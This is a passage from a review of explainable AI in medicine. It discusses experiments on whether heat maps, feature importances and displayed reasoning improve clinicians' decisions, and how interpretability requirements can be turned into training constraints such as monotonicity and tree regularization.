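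| Regulators | Which features does the model use? Could an explicit equation replace it? | All five |
| Clinicians | Which past patients resemble this one? What if this characteristic changed? | Feature-based, concept-based, example-based, counterfactual |
| Patients | What led to my prediction? What can I change? | Feature-based, example-based, counterfactual |

The British workshops partly test the table's rows for regulators and clinicians. As the table suggests, regulators wanted to know which features a model relied on overall. They compared three models of heart attack risk. Age ranked first in one model and angina ranked first in the other two, while living in the North East of England ranked fifth in one of the three. The regulators took such differences as a reason to examine several models before choosing one.

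Alattal and colleagues report that regulators had little interest in why a model reached a decision about an individual patient. The regulators were more concerned with whether clinicians could use such explanations safely, and they also wanted to know which groups of patients the model worked poorly for. Imrie and colleagues, however, suggest that regulators examine individual cases.

Clinicians wanted explanations for individual patients but found LIME's charts slow to read, even though the data scientists considered them simple. They also asked about the training data, the model's overall performance and whether a regulator had approved it. The table omits these questions, as it covers only those that post hoc explanations can answer. A hospital that used the table as a checklist would miss some of the information its clinicians want most.

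The workshops included no patients, so they can't be used to check that row. Clinicians in three studies from the review thought explanations could help them discuss risks or more intensive care with patients. The dietitians who already used a malnutrition score daily did not mention it to their patients.

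## Whether the explanations clinicians ask for improve their decisions

Clinicians mostly ask for explanations so that they can check a model's output. They assume that if they could see the reasons, they would accept more of the correct outputs and reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers have tested this assumption in several experiments and often found it to be false.

### What a test has to measure

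A good test compares three conditions: clinicians deciding alone, with the model's output, and with the output plus an explanation. The difference between the first two is the benefit of the model, and only the difference between the second and third is due to the explanation. Without the second condition, researchers can mistake the model's benefit for an effect of the explanation.

The test also has to separate the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, and clinicians' accuracy is *A*ᵣ on those cases and *A*_w on the rest, their overall accuracy is

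*pA*ᵣ + (1 − *p*)*A*_w

Suppose an explanation makes clinicians more likely to follow the model whether or not it is right (invented figures):

| Clinicians' accuracy | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right | 90% | 95% |
| When the model is wrong | 50% | 30% |
| Overall, if the model is right 90% of the time | 86% | 88.5% |
| Overall, if the model is right 70% of the time | 78% | 75.5% |

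An explanation that increases over-reliance can still raise overall accuracy in a hospital where the model is right 90% of the time, and this rise hides the over-reliance. The same explanation can do harm in a hospital with less typical patients, where the model is right only 70% of the time. The share of wrong outputs an experimenter includes therefore partly determines whether the explanation appears to work.

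Trust and satisfaction need separate measurements, because more trust is an improvement only when the model deserves it.

### What researchers usually measure

Researchers more often measure whether people understand or trust an explanation, which is easier than measuring whether it improves their decisions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies. Understanding was the most common measure, used in 33 studies, followed by trust in 30. Only 23 measured how well people did the task, and they scored performance with the prediction and explanation together. Researchers often measured understanding just by asking people whether they understood. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

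Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues count only two of the 82 studies as measuring reliance, which they define as willingness to hand control to the machine. They put studies of how often people changed their decisions in a separate category.

Asking people is a poor substitute for testing them. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. Their review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models, and the results look worse as the measure gets closer to patient safety:

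| What researchers measured | Studies that measured it directly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong outputs | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Even the 68% overstates how often explanations help. One of the 23 positive results comes from an experiment with neurosurgeons in which the model produced nearly all the improvement and its explanation added little.

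### Heat maps on scans and X-rays

In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without help, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. If every neurosurgeon read every scan, that gain was a net increase of about seven correct readings out of 875.

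Although the heat map produced a small net gain, 31% of the changes it prompted were wrong. If each change turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, the net gain of seven came from roughly 13 improvements and six new mistakes.

More detailed explanations can worsen clinicians' decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to a map of the tumour's location. Compared with the prediction alone, the added detail lowered accuracy and made the system harder to understand, but didn't affect trust. In another experiment, 45 emergency doctors saw a model's predictions and heat maps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 during their normal work. They didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. They may have ignored it or already reached the same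 answer.

Over-reliance on the model is the more worrying result. The ten doctors in Pavia who preferred SHAP to two other formats followed the model in 86% of cases, although the researchers had deliberately included cases it got wrong. In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps, with or without numbers, did not make the radiologists less likely to accept wrong suggestions, even though people had designed those explanations by hand. In another study, eye-tracking showed that doctors looked no more closely at explanations when the advice was unsafe.

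The clearest test of whether explanations expose a faulty model is a randomized experiment by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge, from descriptions and chest X-rays, whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased one. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. A randomly chosen group of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

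| What clinicians saw | Change from their accuracy without a model (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, so a careful reader could have noticed the fault. But showing clinicians the heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points they had lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better).

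The clinicians might have done better with training or more time per case. They also answered an online survey and had no patient to examine. Still, the experiment was large and separated good models from bad ones, so it deserves more weight than most of the studies in the reviews.

### Explanations for drug doses

A dosing decision, unlike a diagnosis, may have no single correct answer, so *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how far advice changed the doses doctors chose. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed two drugs for each of 16 patients. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple display of feature importance.

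The AI suggestions strongly influenced the doctors' prescriptions, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their doses, so a developer could not have predicted the explanations' effect from interviews with these doctors alone. The experiment cannot show whether any of the doses were better for patients.

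He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, compared doses with a reference set by three specialists. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases in three rounds, at least a week apart:

| | Alone | With the AI dose | With the AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
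| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The difference in error between plain and explained advice was not significant, so the results don't show that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, as He and colleagues suggest. They base this on explained advice being significantly better than no advice while plain advice was not, but the relevant comparison is between the two kinds of advice. All the clinicians also went through the rounds in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the cases again. Among the senior clinicians, the explanation clearly raised confidence but hardly changed accuracy.

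In ten more cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones. They shuffled the features and their contributions, so that real numbers appeared beside the wrong measurements, and specialists checked that the results made no medical sense. The system's benefit shrank or reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much the doses themselves got worse.

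The insulin experiment shows that clinicians read explanations and that bad ones can hurt, but it tested something different from Jabbour's experiment. Clinicians saw the AI's usual doses with nonsensical reasons, so a clinician who rejected a good dose because of them was under-relying on the system. The experiment did not include wrong doses with sensible reasons, a more dangerous combination.

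The method He and colleagues used to improve their explanations could make that combination more likely. They left the dosing network unchanged and added penalties that favoured explanations consistent with medical knowledge. For example, the penalties discouraged explanations that attributed a lower dose to a rise in blood glucose. The overlap between the ten leading reasons and the factors that specialists would choose rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. This makes the explanations more plausible, but if the network does lower the dose when glucose rises, the penalty may hide that fault from the doctor.

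### When clinicians' favourite format is no more accurate

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians choose the best explanation format from several, using a conversational AI system that diagnosed lung disease. Each of 22 clinicians judged 40 cases, choosing from three possible diagnoses. The explanation took one of four forms, and the AI made few mistakes in half of the blocks of cases and more in the other half.

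| Format | Accuracy | Average time | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Clinicians who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 | 8 |
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 | 5 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 | 3 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 | 2 |

Explanation format significantly affected time, mental effort and trust, but not accuracy. Highlighted text was the most popular and most trusted format, and some clinicians said they liked it because they were used to it. Four clinicians had no favourite. Clinicians found the decision tree less tiring than highlighted text.

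The experiment was not very sensitive to differences in accuracy because clinicians got almost every case right. The best and worst formats differed by about four cases in 220. Every condition included an explanation, so we can't tell from the results whether explaining helped at all. Chu and colleagues also report accuracy for whole blocks of cases rather than for the cases the AI got wrong. Accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5% when the AI was less reliable, which could mean that clinicians caught its errors or that the cases were easy.

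The experiment still gives a good reason to consult clinicians about effort and speed. Chu and colleagues had predicted that clinicians would trust highlighted text least and prefer decision trees, but both predictions were wrong. If two formats lead to equally good decisions, a hospital may as well use the one its staff prefer.

Clinicians may also reject a type of explanation that would help them. Explanations that show similar patients were unpopular in Toronto and in Hou and Wang's survey. But in an experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases, in a design meant to make them think before accepting an answer. In another, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller's Prudence would present them. Their accuracy improved, and their trust came to match the system's reliability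 more closely.

There is limited evidence for Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion that example-based explanations have the most consistent support, though it may turn out to be right. The study they rate most highly had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it measured understanding, trust and satisfaction rather than diagnoses. The two experiments with clinicians had 26 participants in total.

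### Reasoning that a language model displays

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that resembles reasoning, before they answer. A clinician may see the steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display encourages what they call cognitive deference, in which clinicians give the system's judgment more weight than their own.

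They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the system seem to think, and so seem like something a person could defer to. People don't defer to everyone who can think, but deference becomes likely when the user also believes that the system is more expert or objective than they are. The user may then assume that success at one task carries over to others, for example that a model good at spotting pneumonia can also recognize rare lung diseases.

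The steps a model displays may not describe how it reached its answer, as the test of Qwen2.5 by Barbiero and colleagues illustrated. Lack and colleagues add that even when a model accurately describes how it reached a wrong answer, it can still persuade the reader.

The paper contains no experiment, so its claims about chains of thought are based on studies of other kinds of explanation. In a study of paediatric care by McCradden and colleagues, many participants did not notice when two explanations contradicted each other. Some said "the model must know something I don't" when an explanation conflicted with known medical facts. Lack and colleagues also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues on choosing antidepressants, in which specific explanations seemed to make clinicians more likely to follow wrong recommendations.

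Evidence from dermatology suggests that the effect of explanations depends on the user's experience. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xuhai Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats, including explanations written by a language model. According to Lack and colleagues, these explanations made laypeople more likely to accept the AI's answer uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice.

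Lack and colleagues recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons, which goes further than their evidence supports. None of the studies they cite compared clinicians who saw a chain of thought with clinicians who saw only the answer, though that experiment would be cheap. Until someone runs it, a hospital has good reason not to treat displayed reasoning as a safety feature, but weaker reason to ban it.

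### The dispute over post hoc explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) anticipated many of these results in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. They argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a clinician about an individual decision.

Like Rudin, they object that a heat map does not show what the network detected in the highlighted area. The doctor has to infer this, and tends to assume that the network used the features a doctor would use. The explanation can also be wrong, so the doctor has two uncertain outputs to judge instead of one. Even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is correct.

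Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals, and they warn regulators against making explainability a condition of use. They still see a use for explanations in development. A developer who examines many of them together may find a fault in the model, such as reliance on the hospital's stamp on the X-ray.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model but argue that they are still useful. They note that scientists learn a great deal from idealized models that are strictly false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match the mental process behind their judgment. They claim that post-hoc explanations can help users predict the model's behaviour, make teams of clinicians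 and AI more accurate, and let clinicians justify their decisions.

The main evidence supporters give that explanations improve accuracy is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024). Radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays, and those who saw heat maps with the system's prediction were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the prediction. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, as clinicians predict when they ask for explanations.

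The task may explain part of the difference from the neurosurgeons' result. A lung lesion is in a particular place, so a radiologist can look at the spot the map highlights and see whether there is a lesion, without knowing much about how the network used that spot. The graph in Trondheim similarly directed clinicians to a few seconds of video. A nurse who learns that a fast pulse contributed to a DeepCARS score can measure the pulse again, but cannot check by looking at the patient whether a cardiac arrest will happen tomorrow. This is only a guess, and the experiment with 92 radiologists is evidence that pointing to a place is not always enough.

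The other arguments are less convincing. The apartment experiments showed that people who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. The faults of human colleagues' explanations don't help a hospital decide whether to add an explanation to the screen. A doctor can also question a colleague further, and the colleague shares responsibility for the advice.

In response to the worry about over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest slowing users down, such as by making them wait 30 seconds or record their own judgment before they see the AI's. These measures may well work for a radiologist with a list of scans, but a night nurse with a minute to respond to an alert would lose half of it to a 30-second wait.

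The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hatherley and colleagues need only show that post hoc explanations help under some conditions, and Senoner's experiment does that. Ghassemi and colleagues object to relying on explanations as a safeguard for individual patients, and Jabbour's experiment supports their objection. A hospital should therefore assume that an explanation has no effect on accuracy until someone has tested it on a similar task. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), supports this caution. Many of the studies reported that explanations helped people understand the system and make accurate diagnoses, but several experiments found that some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

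### When a preference counts as a requirement

None of this means that developers should stop asking clinicians what they want. It means that most requests have two parts, and clinicians are a much better authority on one than on the other. They know what they are trying to do, how long they have and what they would refuse to use. They are less reliable about which display would help, since that is a prediction about their own behaviour. These are some typical requests divided in this way:

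| Request | Requirement | Hypothesis to test |
|---|---|---|
| Show the main reasons for an alert | Nurses must be able to recognize wrong alerts | A list of reasons helps them do so |
| Leave out similar patients | The screen must take no more than a few seconds to read | Similar patients would not improve decisions |
| Describe the training data | Staff must be able to find out which patients the model learned from | Staff who know this rely on the model less for unusual patients |
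| Warn when blood results are missing | The warning must appear beside the score | Staff then check the patient before acting |

The last two requests can become requirements without an experiment, because they are for facts that are true or false however people use them, and those facts are easy to provide. A developer should be stricter about displays meant to show the model's reasoning, because these can persuade people to accept a wrong output. If nurses refuse to use a system without an explanation, that is important for adoption, but adding an explanation that only makes them comfortable could be worse than leaving the system unused.

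Testing a hypothesis properly takes more people than most of these studies had. Suppose nurses recognize half of all wrong alerts, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 60%. The hospital needs about 390 decisions on wrong alerts with the explanation and another 390 without it. If each nurse judges ten wrong alerts, each group needs roughly 40 nurses, and somewhat more because one nurse's answers tend to be similar. The nurses must also judge many correct alerts, or they will learn to reject everything. One hospital may struggle to recruit so many nurses, but several hospitals using the same system could recruit them together.

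A test smaller than a trial can still rule out a bad design. If three of the first five nurses misread a chart, the chart clearly has to change.

### Needs that accuracy does not capture

An explanation could be necessary even if it doesn't change accuracy. The Toronto clinicians wanted explanations mainly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed studies in which some clinicians worried about who would be liable if they followed a model and the patient was harmed. Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discuss accountability but rarely test anything related to it.

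These needs are real, but they do not necessarily require an account of the model's reasoning. Lack and colleagues point out that the law requires doctors to use tools as a reasonable, competent doctor would. They cite the philosopher Alex John London's argument that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how the drugs work, because good trials show that they help similar patients. Similarly, a doctor could justify acting on a DeepCARS alert by citing the patient's condition and the system's record in similar hospitals. Hatherley and colleagues agree that a justification is stronger with such information, and with facts about who designed the system and how they tried to prevent bias.

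Explanations of individual outputs are more important when the doctor and the model disagree, or when a patient asks why the hospital treated them differently from someone else. In these cases, an unfaithful explanation does harm that accuracy tests cannot detect. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but really fears losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Likewise, if a sepsis alert lists fever as the reason when a blood culture order triggered it, the doctor's notes will contain a medically sound reason that had nothing to do with the alert. An investigator who reads the notes will then look for the fault in the wrong place.

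A requirement for justification or accountability therefore needs its own tests. The developer can change the cited inputs and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. The hospital can ask a colleague who was not there to judge from the notes whether each decision was reasonable, and include some decisions that were not. If the colleague approves the bad decisions as readily as the good ones, the explanation helps doctors defend themselves without making them more accountable.

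## Turning a clinical requirement into a constraint on the model

A requirement such as "nurses must be able to recognize wrong alerts" describes what a system is for, but the software that trains a model can only use properties it can calculate. Someone has to translate the requirement into conditions on the model. This can change the meaning, so clinicians should see the conditions before anyone trains a model with them.

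### Four requests about one alert

In the example of the imaginary 74-year-old whose DeepCARS score reached 96, a nurse might make four requests about a system to replace DeepCARS. An engineer can respond by changing the data, the training objective (the quantity that training is meant to minimize), the structure of the model, or only the screen. The figures for the new system are invented.

**"Show me what changed."** The simplest answer is a score for each time window, such as 83 at 2 a.m. and 96 at 4 a.m. Any model that can run on each set of observations can supply this, as long as the data include the times. If the nurse wants to know which measurement raised the score, the structure matters. When the score is a sum of separate terms *f*ⱼ, one for each measurement *x*ⱼ, the change in the score is exactly the sum of the changes in the terms:

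score(4 a.m.) − score(2 a.m.) = Σ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ at 4 a.m.) − *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ at 2 a.m.)]

Faster breathing might account for 8 of the 13 extra points, a faster pulse for 4 and everything else for 1. Age contributes nothing because it hasn't changed. When a network's inputs interact, there is no single correct way to divide the increase, so the software must use a convention such as the Shapley value.

**"It must not contradict physiology"** becomes a monotonicity condition, which requires the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. The engineer has to ask over what range, because very slow breathing is dangerous too. The condition might be that the score never falls as breathing rises above 20 a minute while the other inputs stay the same. Holding the other inputs fixed can cause trouble, because "faster breathing means higher risk" may be true of patients in general but false among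 patients who match on every other input. Similarly, the weight for vaccination in Lipton's flu example could change sign when the model included age.

**"I have ten seconds."** This requirement limits the number of terms. If nurses need about three seconds to read a line, they have time for three lines. The engineer can build a model with only three terms, or show the largest terms of a bigger model and combine the rest into one line. If the combined line is often large, the display hides too much and the model itself needs fewer terms.

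The nurse's request, "Tell me when it is guessing," becomes a requirement for calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% have the event. The DeepCARS score is not a probability, but software can convert such scores into probabilities using the hospital's recent outcomes. No model structure can guarantee calibration, because calibration also depends on the patients. Calibration alone doesn't meet the nurse's request. A model that gave everyone the ward's average risk would be calibrated but couldn't show which patients were at higher risk, so the system also needs a range around each estimate and a warning when a measurement is missing.

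| Request | Property to enforce | Where it mainly belongs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show me what changed | Changes in the terms add up to the change in the score | Structure, plus times in the data | Add up the terms for any patient |
| It must not contradict physiology | The score never falls as breathing rises above 20 | Structure | Inspect the stored values for breathing |
| I have ten seconds | Three lines at most, including one for the remainder | Training objective, which can penalize extra terms, and screen | Time the nurses and record the size of the remainder |
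| Tell me when it is guessing | Predicted and observed risks agree, and the range is wider where there are few similar patients | Local data and screen | Compare predictions with recent outcomes |

### The constrained problem

Barbiero and colleagues write the general task as a constrained problem:

minimize *L*(*f*(*z*; θ), *y*) over θ, such that *f* is interpretable for *h*

*z* is a patient's record, *y* is what happened to the patient, *f* is the model, θ stands for the model's stored numbers, *L* is the prediction error and *h* is the user. The phrase "interpretable for *h*" is a placeholder that the engineer can replace, for the night nurse, with the conditions in the table.

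The engineer can solve the problem in two ways. One is to add a penalty to the prediction error, so that training minimizes *L* + λ*P*, where *P* measures how badly the model breaks the condition and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The other is to choose a structure that cannot break the condition, so that training searches only models of that form.

### Penalties encourage and structures guarantee

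The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Suppose doctors add the rule that asthma must never lower the predicted risk. In the records, patients with asthma did die less often, so breaking the rule reduces the average prediction error, say by 0.010. If the violation measures 0.3 and λ is 0.01, the penalty is only 0.003, so training will keep the violation. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.030, which outweighs the reduction in error, so training will favor obeying the rule. The engineer has to find a suitable λ by trial and error, then check whether the finished model obeys the rule.

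A penalty also works only on the cases that the software checks during training. Barbiero and colleagues trained small networks whose output was supposed to depend on only one concept. They penalized one network for breaking this condition at a single point, and built the condition into the structure of another. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the penalized network did about as well as the other at that point, but worse across the rest of the range. This was a harsh test because penalizing more points would have helped, but no finite set of checks covers every possible patient.

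Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, use both approaches in one model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and a separate surface for some pairs of inputs. They enforce monotonicity through structure. For a chosen input, the model stores values at several points and joins them with straight lines. After every training step, the software moves the values to the nearest set in the right order. If a hospital did this for pulses of 90, 100, 110 and 120, and a training step produced the values 4, 9, 7 and 15, the software would change them to 4, 8, 8 and 15. The curve then cannot fall between 90 and 120, even at pulses that never occurred in the training data.

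They instead enforce smoothness with a penalty that adds up how sharply each curve bends at closely spaced points. This is sensible because a slightly bumpy curve is a nuisance, while a premium that falls as a driver's claims record gets worse is hard to defend. In one of their tests on artificial data, the penalty flattened some real bends.

An X-ray model can be structured so that the diagnosis depends only on a score labelled "bone spur", but that structure doesn't ensure that the score measures bone spurs. Barbiero and colleagues offer a structure for matching the user's ranking of cases, but their proof covers only pairs of training examples. In the language models they built, they relied on a penalty to encourage this match.

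### Training a network that a small tree can imitate

The limit of ten seconds is harder to express for a neural network, which has no short list of terms. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, penalize a network according to how long a person would need to work through a decision tree that imitates it. The method, called tree regularization, repeats these steps during training:

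1. Run the network on the training cases and record its yes/no predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks, on average, before it reaches an answer.
4. Add that average, multiplied by λ, to the prediction error.

Training adjusts a network by calculating how a tiny change in each stored number would affect the objective. This effect can't be calculated directly for a tree's average path length, so Wu and colleagues train a second, small network to estimate the length from the main network's stored numbers, and use the estimate as the penalty.

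They tested the method on hourly records from 11,786 intensive care patients with sepsis. When the imitating tree used an average of two to ten questions per prediction, networks with the tree penalty had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with standard penalties. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it.

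A sepsis specialist read the trees and found that the one for mechanical ventilation used sensible measurements, all related to breathing. The tree for death in hospital predicted a high risk for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for others with organ failure. These predictions led to ideas about what information the model might be missing. This is a good example of finding a problem by reading a model, though only one person read the trees.

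However, the tree for death in hospital agreed with its network on only 81% of test cases, while the best trees for other outcomes reached 93%. A doctor who follows the tree could therefore get an answer that differs from the network's for about one patient in five. Rudin's objection to stand-ins applies here, although the training makes the tree a closer match to the network. Wu and colleagues also count paths of up to 25 questions as short enough to work through by hand, but a nurse would need far longer than ten seconds to do so. For cases where one tree fits badly, Wu and Parbhoo (2019), in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, encourage a separate small tree in each of several situations defined in advance.

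### Who chooses the constraints

Laub and colleagues want experts in each industry to define what an interpretable model must satisfy, so that people can check a model against a list instead of arguing about it. Their list for insurance has six items: visible effects of single inputs, visible interactions, a ranking of inputs by importance, few inputs, monotonicity and smoothness. The list is plausible, but they took it from existing pricing models and the research literature without consulting actuaries or customers.

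A hospital example gives clinicians a larger part. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, recalculated the points in a checklist that nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals complete every shift. The new points had to obey these constraints:

- No risk factor may have negative points.
- A higher level of a risk factor, such as an older age group, may not get fewer points than a lower level.
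- The cut-offs for moderate and high risk stay at 6 and 13, so nurses can use the form as before.

They compared the result with XGBoost, which adds together many decision trees and has no such constraints. The table gives the AUC for telling high-risk hospital stays from low-risk ones:

| Model | Checklist items only | With 22 more items from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Existing points | 0.86 | |
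| Constrained points | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

At the cut-off of 6, the constrained points with the extra items wrongly flagged 33% of low-risk stays instead of 46%, and still caught 95% of high-risk stays.

The constraints seem to lower performance by about 0.03, but the models were predicting which patients counted as high risk, not which ones fell. Falls are rare, and nurses try to prevent them, so the researchers mostly defined high risk by how many intensive preventive measures a patient received. Under this definition, 108 of the 498 stays with a fall counted as low risk. XGBoost may simply be better at predicting what nurses do. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also found that the constrained points were more robust to changes in the definition of high risk.

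### Whether constraints cost accuracy

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exactly when none of the accurate models is interpretable. If at least one is, a developer who finds it can have both.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how a constraint can raise, lower or not affect accuracy. They call the set of all models under consideration *H* and the interpretable ones *H*ᵢ. A trained model's error has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. It can't be lower in *H*ᵢ than in *H*, because every model in *H*ᵢ is also in *H*. Estimation error is the extra error that arises because training had limited data and did not find the best model. It is often lower in the smaller set, which gives training fewer ways to mistake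 chance patterns for real ones. These invented figures show how the balance can change:

| | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 patients, any model | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| 300 patients, interpretable models only | 12% | 2% | 14% |
| 100,000 patients, any model | 10% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| 100,000 patients, interpretable models only | 12% | 0.1% | 12.1% |

The constraint improves accuracy with 300 patients but lowers it by 1.7 percentage points with 100,000. The standard upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(*C*/*m*), where *C* measures how flexible the set of models is and *m* is the number of patients. A small hospital that trains its own model is therefore more likely to gain from constraints than a company with records from many hospitals.

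The analysis assumes that someone decides which models count as interpretable without looking at the training data. A team that trains a model, shows it to doctors and removes the terms the doctors dislike breaks this assumption. This may still be good practice, but the analysis doesn't cover it.

Constraints can also make training slower. Dziugaite and colleagues describe rules with three alternatives, such as "fever and fast breathing, or low blood pressure and confusion, or low oxygen". Even when an accurate rule of this form exists, finding it can take impractically long. It is easy to find an equivalent rule in a longer form, but with thirty signs the software may have to consider 216,000 combinations of three conditions, and the resulting rule may be too long to read. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods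 on 216 datasets and found that methods that explicitly search for short models took significantly longer to train. A hospital can usually accept slower training, since training happens rarely and nurses read the result every night.

#### The case for trying a readable model first

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds an argument about stakes to Rudin's objections to post hoc explanations. Researchers developed machine learning mainly for tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing online advertisements, where a mistake does little harm, but in a high-stakes decision even one mistake may be unacceptable. Yet most developers never try to build an interpretable model, so they cannot know whether they needed the black box. Laub and colleagues report that Rudin also argues an interpretable model can end up more accurate, because developers can see its faults and fix them.

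This is a convincing reason to make developers try a constrained model first. It is a less convincing reason to ban unconstrained ones, because missed cardiac arrests are high-stakes mistakes too. If a network catches more of them than the best readable model trained on the same data, a hospital that rejects the network also puts patients at risk.

The insurance model supports Rudin's view. On records of 163,212 Belgian car insurance policies, it predicted the number of claims slightly better than an unconstrained neural network on all three measures that Laub and colleagues used. On the main measure, where lower is better, it scored 37.88 and the network scored 37.95. A difference of 0.2% on one test set is too small to show that the constraints helped, but it suggests they did little harm. The model also did well on artificial data, but Laub and colleagues generated those data by adding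 up the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, which is the form their model assumes.

#### The claim that the trade-off is an artefact

Barbiero and colleagues go further and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They tested this on small language models with 4 to 10 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The interpretable models used 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one.

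A model that predicted words from the concepts alone had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. The researchers closed most of this gap by adding a residual, a second route that lets the model use information the concepts leave out. In their best version, training the residual cannot alter the readable part, so switching the residual off leaves the same readable model that training without it would have produced. With the residual off, perplexity returned to about the level of the concepts alone.

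The trade-off between accuracy and readability therefore remains, but it is now between two parts of the same model. The accurate predictions depend on a part that nobody can read, and the readable part alone is much less accurate. The best version also had about 40% more stored numbers than the ordinary model, which may have helped it. None of the tests involved patients.

The design could still be useful in a hospital because it shows how much of a prediction the readable part accounts for, which neither SHAP nor a heat map does. If a patient scores 96, with 90 points from the readable terms and the rest from the residual, the doctor can check most of the score. If only 40 points come from the readable terms, the doctor knows that the reasons on the screen explain less than half of it.

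How much a constraint reduces accuracy depends on the constraint and the data, so a developer should train the model with and without each constraint and report the difference. A constraint based on a true fact about physiology may not reduce accuracy at all, while a limit of three terms may reduce it a lot. The developer also needs to check what the accuracy score measures, because preventing the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective would make it less accurate on the old records but safer for deciding who needs urgent care.

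### Requirements from institutions

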